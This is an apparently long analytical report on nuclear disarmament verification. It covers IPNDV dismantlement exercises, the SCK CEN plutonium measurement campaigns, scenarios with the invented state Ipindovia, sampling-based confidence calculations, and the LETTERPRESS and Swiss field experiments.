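Exercises like this are good at exposing faults in procedures. The teams discovered that two documents gave different staffing limits, that the sealing equipment was not where they needed it, and that inspectors could not work for long in the suits. These findings do not depend on whether the container holds a warhead or a decoy. According to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, Steinar Høibråten, who led a team of inspectors, said at a meeting in New York in 2022 that people could not learn these lessons behind a desk.

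Niemeyer and colleagues concluded from the 2019 exercise that states with and without nuclear weapons can verify disarmament together. The exercise supports the claim that mixed teams can work under managed access, but it is weaker evidence that such teams could protect real secrets, because the decoy had no weapon design to reveal. Westerich-Fellner, in *Nuclear disarmament verification and the NPT*, goes further and writes that the exercises demonstrate the "practical feasibility" of the procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 result. The evaluators called the partnership's concepts sound but in need of polishing. The 2022 failure does not refute the concepts, because much of it came from inexperience, but one inconclusive inspection cannot establish that they are sound.

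The organisers acknowledged several limits. Quinet told Kindler that the exercise tested only the inspection procedures around a warhead's dismantlement and did not simulate the physical dismantlement itself. He added that it was not meant to produce a single model, because the negotiators of any future treaty would have to write their own rules. The evaluators recommended a dry run in which nuclear-weapon states could advise on how a real plant operates.

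Because the teams worked with a decoy, they avoided the measurement and safety problems of a real warhead. The electronic seal and laptops used at Jülich, for example, would need safety approval before anyone brought them near explosives. A weapons plant would also have secret equipment and other work under way, conditions that three rooms in a research institute cannot reproduce.

The exercises provide even less evidence about a host that is trying to cheat. In 2022 the hosts' role was to show that Ipindovia kept its promises, and the inspectors found opportunities for diversion but no sign of it. The result suggests that an honest but careless host can fail an inspection. It does not show how often inspectors would catch a dishonest host, or whether a careful cheat could pass every check. To find out, organisers could repeat the exercise many times and secretly tell some host teams to remove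 the source. Members of the partnership told the New York meeting that they wanted to study verification in hostile environments and verification of large numbers of warheads.

Repeating the whole exercise would take a lot of labor, since the 2022 exercise alone took thousands of working hours. Testing individual checks, such as whether a detector can find shielded plutonium, would take less labor in separate trials with real nuclear material.

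## The measurement campaigns at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre, 2019 and 2023

The Belgian Nuclear Research Centre (SCK CEN), in Mol, hosted measurement campaigns in September 2019 and September 2023, the second called BeCamp2. They let the partnership's members test how well their detectors recognised plutonium, which the exercises at Jülich could not show because the radioactive source there contained none. Ten teams brought detectors each time. Some of them could identify plutonium and estimate its mass, but a team that relied on neutrons alone concluded that it also needed other techniques. The campaigns did not settle how to turn a good detector into equipment that both host and inspectors would trust.

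### Why the teams needed real plutonium

A substitute reproduces only part of plutonium's radiation. The californium at Jülich releases nearly four neutrons each time an atom splits, while plutonium-240 releases about two. The barium beside the californium emits gamma rays at different energies from plutonium's. In *Detecting and characterizing special nuclear material for nuclear nonproliferation applications* (2023), Pozzi, He and colleagues argue that scientists cannot develop better instruments without experiments on the material itself.

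At the end of Phase I, the partnership named "testing and exercising potentially promising technologies and procedures" as a key next step. According to IPNDV's *Technology Exercise to Investigate Performance of Measurement Methods* (2020), Belgium responded by proposing the first campaign, which ran from 9 to 26 September 2019. NTI said the campaign aimed to assess ways of detecting the presence or absence of nuclear material and to distinguish weapon-grade from civil-grade material.

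SCK CEN supplied pins of mixed-oxide fuel, a ceramic of uranium oxide and plutonium oxide. No reactor had used the fuel, so it lacked the intensely radioactive waste products that would have swamped the detectors. Borella, Rossa and colleagues (2021) note in *A Measurement Campaign In Support Of Technologies For Disarmament Verification* that scientists had previously used the fuel to check computer simulations of neutrons. Its composition was therefore well known, and the teams could compare their results with it.

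Plutonium made up as much as 14 percent of the fuel by weight. The organisers say that at most 93 percent of that plutonium was plutonium-239. *nFacet 3D* (Reed and Vacheret, 2022), which presents measurements of two fuel assemblies, gives 79 and 96 percent. It is unclear why the 93 and 96 percent figures differ, but both describe weapon-grade plutonium.

Thirty people from ten countries took part, according to IPNDV's *Phase II Summary Report* (2019). The teams chose how much fuel to measure and whether to put shielding in front of it. They made only passive measurements, with instruments that included germanium and cadmium zinc telluride detectors for gamma rays, flat "slab" counters filled with helium-3 for neutrons, and nFacet 3D, a block of 64 plastic cubes that can detect both gamma rays and neutrons.

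### Using gamma rays to identify the isotopes

Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Weapon designers want plutonium-239. They try to limit plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for longer, because it emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. The ratio of the two isotopes therefore helps to distinguish weapon-grade plutonium from the plutonium in used civilian fuel.

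Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A good detector sorts the gamma rays by energy and produces a graph with a peak at each energy. Plutonium-240, for example, has a peak at about 642 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy), and plutonium-239 has one at about 646. An analyst counts the gamma rays in each peak and divides by the known rate at which a gram of that isotope emits them. Dividing one result by the other gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.

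The ratio is more useful than either count alone. Moving the detector away or adding a sheet of steel weakens both peaks almost equally because their energies are so close. The ratio hardly changes, so the inspectors do not need to know exactly what lies between the plutonium and the detector.

The 2017 exercise required more than 90 percent plutonium-239. If nearly all the rest is plutonium-240, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 at that limit is 10 to 90, or about 0.11, so a test could reasonably require a ratio below 0.1. Plutonium with 93 percent plutonium-239 and 6 percent plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 0.065 and passes, while plutonium with 60 percent plutonium-239 and 24 percent plutonium-240 has a ratio of 0.4 and fails. The two assemblies that Reed and Vacheret describe would also fall on opposite sides of the limit. The ratio for the 96 percent material cannot exceed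 4/96, or about 0.04, and the ratio for the 79 percent material is probably between 0.2 and 0.27.

This test needs a detector that can separate two peaks less than 4 keV apart. Germanium can do this but must be cooled to very low temperatures. Cadmium zinc telluride works at room temperature and fits in a portable instrument, but its peaks are broader, so the two would merge. An analyst would have to rely on peaks that are further apart, which are more sensitive to shielding.

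Measuring gamma rays is a poor way to estimate the mass of plutonium, because plutonium is so dense that it absorbs most of its own gamma rays. The ones that reach the detector come mainly from a thin layer near the surface, so a hollow shell and a solid ball can give similar readings.

### Using neutrons to estimate the mass

Neutrons escape from deep inside the metal. A gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,000 neutrons a second because some of its atoms split spontaneously. A gram of plutonium-239 emits about one neutron every 50 seconds, so nearly all the neutrons from spontaneous splitting come from plutonium-240, even though it is the less common isotope.

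An atom that splits usually releases two or more neutrons at once, while many background neutrons arrive singly. In coincidence counting, the electronics record how often neutrons arrive close together and subtract the pairs that would occur by chance. The remaining pairs indicate how fast atoms are splitting, and that rate gives the mass of plutonium-240.

Combining this figure with the gamma-ray result then gives the total plutonium mass. If the counter indicates 60 grams of plutonium-240, the container holds 1 kilogram of plutonium when that isotope makes up 6 percent of the total, but only 250 grams when it makes up 24 percent. Neutron counting alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

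Some neutrons from the plutonium split other plutonium atoms, which produces extra pairs of neutrons and makes the mass seem larger. In oxide fuel, alpha particles from the plutonium also knock single neutrons out of oxygen atoms. Single neutrons don't directly add much to a count of pairs, but they can split atoms and produce pairs that do.

### What the 2019 detectors showed

SCK CEN tested coincidence counting with the helium-3 slabs and published the results in *Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* (2023). The researchers first calculated the plutonium mass with the point model, a standard set of equations that treats the plutonium as if it were concentrated at a single point. The calculated masses were 15 percent too low on average.

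The researchers then simulated the whole arrangement on a computer, including the size of the source, the detector, and the walls, floor and ceiling. With this calibration, the estimated masses were typically a few percent too high, although some were much further off. Further calculations indicated that neutrons from oxygen matter when many neutrons go on to split other atoms.

Errors of this size probably arise partly because the counter has to detect both neutrons of a pair. If it detects 10 percent of all neutrons, it detects about 1 percent of the pairs. An 8 percent error in the assumed efficiency therefore shifts the calculated mass by about 15 percent.

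A reading 15 percent too low would make a 550-gram lump of plutonium fail the 500-gram test from 2017, but a warhead with several kilograms would still pass easily. The error is more serious if inspectors want to confirm that all the plutonium has left the dismantlement room, since 15 percent of a 4-kilogram core is 600 grams. Comparing two measurements of the same object would cancel much of the error, but dismantlement changes the object's surroundings.

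The better calibration also relied on the size and composition of the fuel, which the researchers knew and could put into the simulation. Those details would be secret for a warhead, so inspectors would not have them.

nFacet 3D provided different information. Fast neutrons travel further into the block of cubes before they stop, so the pattern of counts gives a rough idea of their speed, and the side with the most counts points toward the source. In 2019 the team used it only for neutrons. Reed, Vacheret and colleagues (2021), in *Nfacet 3d*, report that it found the direction of the fuel, with a small bias that needed further study. They describe its ability to identify the type of source as a proof of concept.

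An instrument that measures only neutron direction and speed would struggle to tell a warhead from a decoy like the one at Jülich, because the neutrons from californium and plutonium have similar energies. Inspectors could rule out such a decoy by looking for plutonium's gamma-ray peaks.

### Shielding, background and measuring time

The nFacet team measured the fuel bare, behind cadmium, and behind a combination of polyethylene and lead. Five centimetres of lead stop more than 99 percent of the gamma rays used in the isotope test but let most neutrons through. Polyethylene slows neutrons, and cadmium absorbs slow ones. A host who wanted to hide plutonium would probably combine several materials, which would add weight and bulk that inspectors might notice.

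Reed and Vacheret report that a radium-beryllium source and fuel assemblies in the next room also created a large neutron background at Mol, which the team had to subtract from its measurements. A weapons plant would present the same problem if it stored other warheads nearby.

The building mattered too, since neutrons bounce off concrete and return to the detector. Kreutle, Borella and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Monte Carlo Simulations In The Context Of Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, simulated the 2019 measurements with three computer codes and found that the building's structure had a significant effect. In a later test in Finland, Béraud, Lehaut and Vacheret (2025), in *Directional Detection and Fissile Material Identification with the nFacet 3D detector*, measured at least twice as many neutrons from a source indoors as outdoors. Inspectors who calibrated a detector in one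 room and used it in another could be badly wrong about the mass of nuclear material.

Longer measurements make faint signals easier to detect, up to a point. Suppose the background produces 100 counts a second and hidden plutonium adds one. After 100 seconds, the plutonium has added 100 counts, which is no more than the normal random variation in the background. After 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, it has added 10,000 counts, ten times the random variation. But if the background is 1 percent higher throughout the measurement because someone has moved a container next door, that also adds 10,000 counts, and measuring for longer cannot distinguish this increase from plutonium.

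The absence of plutonium is harder to verify than its presence. Clear plutonium peaks show that it is present, but a reading of nothing could mean an empty container or a well-shielded one. To claim absence, inspectors have to state how much plutonium they could have missed, and behind how much shielding.

### Unknown items in 2023

In 2019 the teams knew what they were measuring, but for BeCamp2, SCK CEN prepared items whose contents they did not know. The items were made using radioactive sources, including plutonium and uranium-235, with various shielding materials. The teams filled in a questionnaire based on the questions inspectors would face. *Results of the BeCamp2 measurement campaign*, published in December 2025, gives two examples of these questions: whether nuclear material that could be used in a weapon was absent, and whether an item belonged to the same class as a reference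 item.

The change to unknown items brought the campaign closer to an inspection. A team measuring a known fuel pin can keep adjusting its analysis until the answer looks right, but it cannot do that with an unknown item. The organisers also had to consider which answers to count as correct, given what each instrument could detect. A neutron detector might miss shielded uranium even if its operators made no mistake.

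Uranium was a valuable addition because it is harder to detect than plutonium. A kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits roughly 60,000 neutrons a second, while a kilogram of highly enriched uranium emits about one. The main gamma ray from uranium-235 has an energy of only 186 keV, so a thin sheet of lead can block it. SCK CEN therefore let teams try active interrogation, in which a neutron source splits some of the uranium atoms and a detector picks up the neutrons they release. The source at Mol was surrounded by material that slowed its neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235.

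The nFacet 3D team could tell samples containing uranium from those containing plutonium. Béraud (2025) explains in *Directional Detection and Fissile Material Identification* that the team identified plutonium from fast and slow neutrons together with gamma rays. The team detected uranium-235 only indirectly, from the pattern of high-energy gamma rays, which leaves more room for error if other materials produce a similar pattern.

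A German team used two neutron counters to check whether an unknown assembly matched a template measured earlier. In *Neutron multiplicity measurement for nuclear disarmament verification*, Schumann, Baron and colleagues (2025) concluded that neutron measurements are valuable for this purpose but need support from other techniques, such as gamma-ray measurement. Two items can emit similar numbers of neutrons while containing different mixtures of isotopes, as in the 60-gram example above.

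### Explosives and dense metals

The Mol campaigns concentrated on nuclear material. The partnership looked at explosives separately in June 2019, when the Dutch research organisation TNO demonstrated X-ray imaging, neutron detection and vapour tests. IPNDV says only that these methods "could be used" to detect the presence or absence of explosive. X-ray images might reveal a warhead's design, and a vapour test requires molecules to escape from the container.

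Elsewhere, Chichester, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)*, demonstrated a passive way to confirm whether explosive is present near plutonium. This could help fill the gap the partnership had identified, but because the method was designed around plutonium, it may not help with a weapon that contains only uranium.

In December 2019, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories demonstrated a technique that could help detect plutonium behind shielding. It uses muons, particles created when cosmic rays strike the atmosphere, which pass through thick objects and change direction most sharply in dense, heavy metals. A detector tracks the muons entering and leaving an object and builds a three-dimensional image, in which lead shielding would show up instead of hiding the plutonium. The image could expose secret details, but the Canadians had written preliminary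 software that automatically detects whether shielded heavy metal is present. Showing inspectors only that result would protect the design.

### From a working detector to a trusted one

IPNDV's summary of the 2019 campaign mentions no test of an information barrier, the equipment that shows inspectors only a yes or a no. Testing one was not among the stated aims in 2023 either. Scientists could publish detailed results from Mol because the fuel was not secret. In June 2019, participants in a partnership exercise listed four priority problems for technology: templates, information barriers, measuring absence and detecting highly enriched uranium. BeCamp2 was relevant to all of these except information barriers.

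Adding an information barrier to a proven detector is difficult because experts can no longer examine the measurements. At Mol, specialists could look at a strange result, suspect the background and measure again. An information barrier applies a fixed rule and displays only a light, so an outlier like those in the 2019 neutron results would produce a wrong answer that nobody could investigate. Loosening the rule to avoid false alarms makes it easier for a fake to pass.

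The fuel also differed from a warhead in ways that affect the measurements. A warhead contains plutonium metal, which lacks the oxygen that produced extra single neutrons in the fuel, but many more secondary fissions occur in a compact core than in thin fuel pins. Explosive around the core would slow and reflect neutrons. The error for a weapon might therefore be larger or smaller than the 15 percent found for the fuel.

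Reed and Vacheret rate nFacet 3D at technology readiness level 7, meaning that developers have demonstrated a prototype in working conditions. The rating is fair for a radiation detector that worked in a busy nuclear facility, but the scale does not measure whether rival governments would accept its results. The host would still have to certify the device and the inspectors would have to authenticate it, and both tasks are easier with simple equipment. Béraud and colleagues use a neural network to calculate the direction of a source with nFacet 3D, and either side would find it much harder to check every part of such software than to check a counter with a fixed threshold.

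The fuel at Mol could help with this problem because its composition is not secret. The host and inspectors could both study the full data from a measurement and compare them with the light on the barrier. They could then repeat the test with the wrong fuel, a shielded container and an empty one before anyone brought the device near a warhead.

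## Scenarios with an invented nuclear-armed state, 2018–2025

The exercises at Jülich and the measurements at Mol dealt with one object at a time. A treaty that limited or abolished a country's arsenal would cover hundreds of warheads at bases, in storage, in transit and in plants, and inspectors would have to judge whether the total was right. The partnership's members began working on this problem in 2018. They first studied declarations, then based much of their Phase III work on an invented nuclear-armed state that has joined a treaty.

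### Checking a declaration

The fourteen-step model follows warheads that the host has already declared, so it assumes the declaration is accurate. In Phase II, one of the partnership's working groups studied how inspectors could check the declaration. According to NTI, another studied how to verify reductions in a declared number of weapons.

A declaration is incorrect if a listed item is not what the host claims, such as an empty container that is supposed to hold a warhead. It is incomplete if something is missing from the list, such as a warhead in a bunker that the host never mentioned. Inspectors can test correctness by examining the listed items at the listed sites. Completeness is much harder to test, because the list does not show where else to look. Inspectors would have to use satellite images, old records and visits to unlisted sites, and compare the amount of fissile material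 the state once produced with the amount it can now account for.

Most nuclear-armed states keep the numbers in such a declaration secret. In its annual review of disarmament, Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) rates only one of the nine nuclear-armed states as highly transparent about its total number of warheads. China has disclosed neither the number nor the types of its weapons. The United Kingdom withholds its operational stockpile figures to complicate an attacker's calculations. A declaration could remain confidential among the parties to a treaty, but those parties might include the governments from which Britain wants to withhold the figures.

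Phase II also included a table-top exercise in Utrecht, in which participants talked through a scenario without handling equipment. According to NTI, the exercise dealt with elements that apply across the fourteen steps.

### A limit of 500, and then zero

For Phase III, the members planned a case study of a whole country with its own weapons programme. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023) quotes the work plan, which used the placeholder name "Country X". By 2024 the working groups were using Ipindovia, the host from the second Jülich exercise. In that exercise, the treaty required a cut to 500 warheads, the level at which the two later scenarios begin.

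Switzerland and the United States explain that the Limitations Working Group studies a scenario in which Ipindovia keeps its arsenal at 500 warheads, while the Reductions Working Group studies one in which it goes from 500 to zero. In both, Ipindovia is one of several countries bound by the agreement. The evidence therefore has to satisfy the other members, including any that have no nuclear weapons and little experience of judging it.

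Under the limit, Ipindovia may keep its declared warheads, so the inspectors would mainly look for extra ones. They would compare the number at each site with the declaration. They would also have to track warhead movements, or the host could show them the same warhead at two bases. Some objects at those bases would be conventional weapons, training dummies or empty containers, and the inspectors would need evidence that none of these was a nuclear warhead. If Ipindovia built 20 new warheads in a year to replace old ones, the inspectors would have to confirm that it had dismantled the same number.

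To reach zero warheads, the host state must dismantle every warhead it has declared. Inspectors need to know that each item entering the plant is a real warhead, that the host does not return the warhead's fissile material to weapons, and that no undeclared warhead remains after the last declared one has been dismantled.

The two scenarios give a dishonest host different reasons to cheat. Suppose 25 of Ipindovia's 500 declared warheads are fakes and it has hidden 25 real ones. This gives it no extra weapons under the limit, because it still has 500 real ones. But if it later agrees to go to zero, it can dismantle 475 real warheads and 25 fakes and keep 25 weapons that nobody else knows about. Inspectors who check only for warheads above the limit could miss a deception that gives the state an advantage years later.

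Zero is harder to verify than a higher limit, mainly because the tolerable error is smaller. Twenty-five hidden warheads would put Ipindovia only 5 percent over a limit of 500, but they would make it the only nuclear power if every other state had disarmed. Carlson, in *Trust but Verify*, describes the challenge as eliminating the weapons without creating instability.

Records of fissile material are unlikely to be accurate enough to rule out such a small number of warheads. If a country made 3 tonnes of plutonium and its accounts are accurate to within 2 percent, the uncertainty is 60 kilograms, enough for 15 warheads at 4 kilograms each. Outsiders also have little information about most countries' production. Hiroshima Prefecture credits only two of the nine nuclear-armed states with a high level of transparency about how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium they have produced for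 military purposes.

Another difficulty is that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would remain. In a joint statement at a 2025 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Hiroshima Prefecture, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and other countries wrote that "the capacity to develop nuclear weapons cannot go to zero". They treated irreversibility as a matter of degree, with legal, technical, economic and political measures making rearmament as difficult as possible. Inspectors in the zero scenario would therefore have to keep working after the last warhead was dismantled.

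Verifying that a state has no warheads is simpler in one respect than verifying a limit of 500. Any warhead anywhere is a violation, so inspectors do not need to keep count or establish whether a warhead they find is permitted.

The amount of work also grows. At the pace the experts assumed in 2017, dismantling 500 warheads one after another would take about 28 years. The United States has worked much faster. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, it dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, an average of about 400 a year, though only 405 of them after September 2020. But it did so without inspectors sealing doors and searching rooms before and after each job, and nobody knows how much full verification would slow a plant down.

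### Practising the journey from missile to storage

The members used exercises to study parts of the process that Phase I had set aside. In the week of 14 June 2021, more than 40 technical and policy experts from 13 countries met online for four days. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that they simulated removing a warhead from a road-mobile intercontinental missile and placing it in storage. These are the first two of the fourteen steps.

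A road-mobile missile makes a scenario demanding. The missile depends on movement to survive, so the host will not want inspectors to learn where it patrols or how it travels. The host and inspectors would need to agree on where to meet the missile, how close the inspectors may stand, and what the host may cover while workers remove the warhead. If the inspectors then lose sight of the container before anyone seals it, they have much less evidence that it holds a warhead.

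Meeting online probably helped the experts practise decisions such as who should be present and what to record. It could not show whether people in protective suits could apply a seal in time or whether a camera would freeze, the kinds of problems that disrupted the inspection at Jülich the following year. The members had little choice because of the pandemic. Ernest Moniz, the head of NTI, said in September 2021 that the partnership had held two virtual exercises over the previous year.

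The next exercise took place in Brussels from 27 to 29 June 2022, at the partnership's first in-person meeting in more than two years. According to NTI, more than 50 people from 19 countries attended. Teams played the hosts and inspectors of a fictional nuclear-weapon state and discussed how to verify the transport and long-term storage of warheads. To help them, Canada paid for three animated films showing the checks before transport, on arrival at the storage site, and during storage. In his opening remarks, Axel Kenes of the Belgian foreign ministry said that nobody knew when the major powers would negotiate arms control agreements again, but that governments had to be ready.

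More than 60 experts from 18 countries met in Sydney that December for a plenary with a smaller exercise. NTI reports that they also visited a nuclear research centre and watched demonstrations of CORIS360, an Australian instrument that detects and images radiation, and of TRIS, the template system used at Jülich.

At its June 2024 meeting in Geneva, the partnership discussed the information barrier, which neither campaign at Mol had set out to test. IPNDV's *Agenda* listed a full-day table-top exercise on the subject and an update on an "Information Barrier Project". Such an exercise can help the two sides agree on what a barrier should display and who may inspect its parts, but it cannot show that a device works.

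All these exercises assumed that governments had already agreed to let inspectors check warheads. In a separate project at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew and colleagues used a table-top exercise to simulate the negotiations themselves. This is a useful complement, because a procedure that experts find workable could still fail when diplomats and military officers bargain over it.

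The partnership's members held another working meeting in Oslo from 2 to 6 June 2025. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that they refined papers on confidence in verification, irreversibility and the concepts behind a verification strategy. They also listed possible future work, including exercises on verifying transport, greater use of national technical means (satellites and other intelligence methods that a state operates itself), and new technologies that might increase confidence.

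### How confidence accumulates

Since 2017 the partnership has held that inspectors cannot be completely certain that nobody has diverted material during a dismantlement. Its members later extended this to disarmament as a whole. According to the European Leadership Network, they concluded that absolute confidence is unattainable and that confidence should be treated as the cumulative result of many monitoring and inspection activities over a long period. Practical, technical and legal factors all affect that confidence.

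Two calculations show what this means. Their figures are illustrative and do not come from the partnership.

Suppose again that 25 of Ipindovia's 500 declared warheads are fakes. The inspectors choose 50 items at random and test each with a method that always recognises a fake. The chance that the first item is real is 475 in 500. If it is, the chance that the second is also real is 474 in 499, and so on down to 426 in 451 for the fiftieth. Multiplying the 50 fractions gives the chance that all the tested items are real, which is about 0.07. By testing a tenth of the items, the inspectors therefore have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

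The result depends heavily on the number of fakes. This table shows the chance of finding at least one among 500 items:

| Number of fakes | 50 items tested | 100 items tested | 250 items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 99.7% | more than 99.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 97% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Sampling is good at detecting large-scale cheating but poor at detecting a single fake. Repeated inspections help. If there are five fakes and the inspectors draw a new random sample of 50 every year, they have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one over five years, provided the host does not replace the fakes.

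Real tests sometimes give wrong results. If the method detects a fake only half the time, the chance of catching a host with 25 fakes falls from 93 percent to about 73 percent. If the equipment wrongly rejects 1 percent of real warheads, 50 tests of genuine items will produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time, so the parties would need an agreed way to repeat a test before accusing anyone.

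The host also must not be able to influence the selection. If it can declare some warheads unavailable because they are under repair or on patrol, it can put the fakes in that group. Inspectors draw the sample from the host's list, so a sample of any size will miss a warhead that the host left off.

The other calculation concerns different checks on the same act of cheating. Suppose a host tries to remove plutonium during a dismantlement, and a seal, a portal monitor and a final measurement each have a 50 percent chance of detecting the removal. If the checks fail independently, the host has a 12.5 percent chance of escaping all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the inspectors have an 87.5 percent chance of catching it. A fourth check of the same quality would raise this to about 94 percent, and further checks would bring it closer to 100 percent without reaching it.

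If one trick defeats all three checks, the extra checks add nothing and the host is caught only half the time. This could happen if all three instruments send their results through one computer that the host has altered. The mishaps with the unsealed container in the second Jülich exercise also happened close together and had related causes, so the inspectors could not treat the remaining evidence as independent.

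The same problem affects repeated tests. If a host designs a fake with just enough plutonium to pass the radiation test, all 25 copies will pass as well. Even if inspectors measured every warhead on the way to zero, the 500 passes would then add little confidence. Using several different checks protects better against a clever cheat than repeating the same check many times.

How much confidence is enough depends on the purpose of verification. A state that expects a 90 percent chance of being caught may decide not to cheat, so inspectors can deter violations they might not detect. But a government about to give up its last warhead may care more about the 10 percent chance that cheating goes undetected. Governments can use calculations to understand the risk they are accepting, but not to settle whether they should accept it.

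### What remains to be done

The European Leadership Network lists four subjects on which the partnership wanted to do more work after its first ten years: the absence of nuclear weapons, the disposition of their material, a systems approach, and methods that use neither radiation measurements nor information barriers.

Verifying that one known site holds no nuclear weapons is fairly manageable. Podvig (2021), in *Verifying The Absence Of Nuclear Weapons In A Field Exercise*, points out that inspectors can check that a base no longer holds weapons without secret information about the weapons themselves. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a trial of this approach at a former air defence site in Switzerland. The zero scenario requires a much larger effort, because inspectors would have to judge whether a whole country is free of weapons after searching only a small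 part of it. Satellite images and other intelligence might help them decide where to go, but governments may be reluctant to share their intelligence with every member of the treaty.

Disposition is the last of the fourteen steps. The Moscow-based PIR Center (2020) judged that no ready-made mechanism existed to verify the disposal of all the components of nuclear weapons, even though inspectors had long experience with civilian nuclear material and with other weapons of mass destruction. Dismantling 500 warheads with 4 kilograms of plutonium each would leave inspectors with 2 tonnes of it to track.

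Analysts using a systems approach study the whole weapons complex to find the combination of checks that would best cover all the ways to cheat. Suppose a host could divert plutonium at the plant, where inspectors would catch it 90 percent of the time, or from a convoy, where they would catch it 20 percent of the time. It would choose the convoy, so another detector at the plant would not lower its chance of success. If inspectors moved staff and equipment so that both figures became 50 percent, the host's best chance of success would fall from 80 to 50 percent.

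Switzerland and the United States assign this work to the Concepts Working Group, which also studies how alternative measures would affect confidence. Bufford (2024), in *10 Years of Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, calls the partnership's results a menu of options and stresses that negotiators would have to combine them efficiently and at reasonable cost. Without a systems approach, negotiators would have little basis for choosing among the options. The partnership has tested many of them individually, but choosing among them also requires estimates of how often each one fails, which a few exercises cannot supply.

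Methods that do not use radiation measurements, such as the New Court and Warhead Passport schemes, could avoid some of the hardest disputes. The host would not have to worry that a detector might reveal a warhead's design, and neither side would need to trust an information barrier. However, inspectors might track a fake warhead without realizing it.

Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, are considering a related approach. In a January 2025 report that Hiroshima Prefecture summarises, the co-chairs of their working group argued for keeping verification as simple as possible. They would focus on fissile material and ask the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor it and the facilities that produce it, without giving anyone access to sensitive weapons data. They concluded that irreversible disarmament could be verified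 this way.

Some researchers have worked out how a state could declare all its fissile material while some of it was still in weapons. Inspectors would check that part only when the material entered disposition and no longer had any secret characteristics. This would spare both sides most of the work inside the dismantlement plant. It would also postpone the full test of the declaration until after the weapons were dismantled, and a shortfall found then could mean either poor bookkeeping or hidden warheads.

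## Field experiments by smaller groups, 2017 and 2023

While the partnership's members were developing their model and exercises, two smaller groups ran experiments at military sites. In October 2017, four governments practised tracking warheads removed from service, using the casings of retired British bombs. In March 2023, a UN research institute and its partners tested whether inspectors could confirm that a former Swiss missile station held no nuclear weapons.

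### Four governments at a former bomb store

The United Kingdom hosted the first exploratory meeting of what became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership in 2015. The other members were Norway, Sweden and the United States. The Quad built on the UK–Norway Initiative and on British and American work that had attracted far less attention.

According to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), the two nuclear-armed members had cooperated on verification since 2000 but did not acknowledge it until Barack Obama's second term. At Burghfield, where Britain assembles and dismantles its weapons, they tested detectors during the dismantlement of a real warhead, which Plant concludes was a retired British Chevaline. In 2011 they staged a monitored dismantlement there of a detailed mock-up containing real fissile material and simulated explosive.

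A 1958 agreement lets the United States and the United Kingdom share sensitive nuclear information, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty places few restrictions on exchanges between two nuclear-weapon states. Norway and Sweden could not take part in such exchanges, so the Quad needed objects that resembled weapons but revealed nothing about weapon design.

The Quad held its two-week exercise, LETTERPRESS, at RAF Honington, a British air base that had once stored nuclear weapons. The players used the remaining storage buildings, realistic handling procedures, and casings and containers from the WE177, a free-fall bomb that Britain retired in 1998.

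The scenario ran from a warhead's removal from deployment to its delivery for dismantlement, a period the International Partnership had set aside in Phase I. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the players tested chain of custody through storage and transport, managed access, and ways to confirm that the site's declaration was complete. They also simulated checks on warheads staying in service and compared them with those due for dismantlement. A treaty that only reduced an arsenal would leave both kinds in the same system, and a host could try to swap them.

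The inspectors in the LETTERPRESS simulation belonged to a fictional multilateral verification body. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) report in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* that both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states contributed to the verification. It is unclear which countries' staff played the hosts.

The Quad had separate groups for management, protocol, simulation, technology and training. Smartt's *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* surveys equipment that the technology group could supply, but it is unclear which items the players used.

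The members also became more cautious about the rules they would publish. In 2016 the United Kingdom said the Quad would give other countries a "model verification protocol". In 2018 the Quad offered "model verification strategies" instead. Plant suspects the British and American governments were more comfortable with the softer wording. He bases this on two phrases and concedes that strategies may be a more realistic goal, so the change in wording is only weak evidence of a disagreement.

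Benz and colleagues call the multilateral body a success within the simulation, but they were judging their own side's exercise. Plant wrote in October 2019 that the members had given only very general briefings and had not published a detailed report like those from the UK–Norway Initiative, though he quotes a senior Swedish participant who "learned more in that two weeks than in any other two weeks". The Quad told a 2019 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had learned lessons about technology, procedures and how multinational inspection teams work.

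It also called LETTERPRESS the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament, in a statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace. The partnership's experts had talked through a dismantlement four months earlier, so the claim is true only of exercises with equipment at a real site.

### Checking that the weapons are gone

LETTERPRESS still required inspectors to follow objects that the host said were warheads. The Swiss experiment tested an approach that avoids warheads. UNIDIR designed it around non-strategic weapons, the short-range arms that New START did not cover.

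Russia and the United States do not normally keep these weapons on missiles or aircraft in peacetime. UNIDIR estimated in 2023 that the United States had about 230 of them, including about 100 bombs at six air bases in Europe, stored in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. Russia had about 1,800, which it could keep at 12 large national storage sites or at about 35 smaller sites near military bases.

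UNIDIR proposes that both sides move these weapons to central stores away from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Inspectors would then visit the emptied sites to confirm that the weapons were gone. Neither side would have to declare how many weapons it had, what types they were or how they were built.

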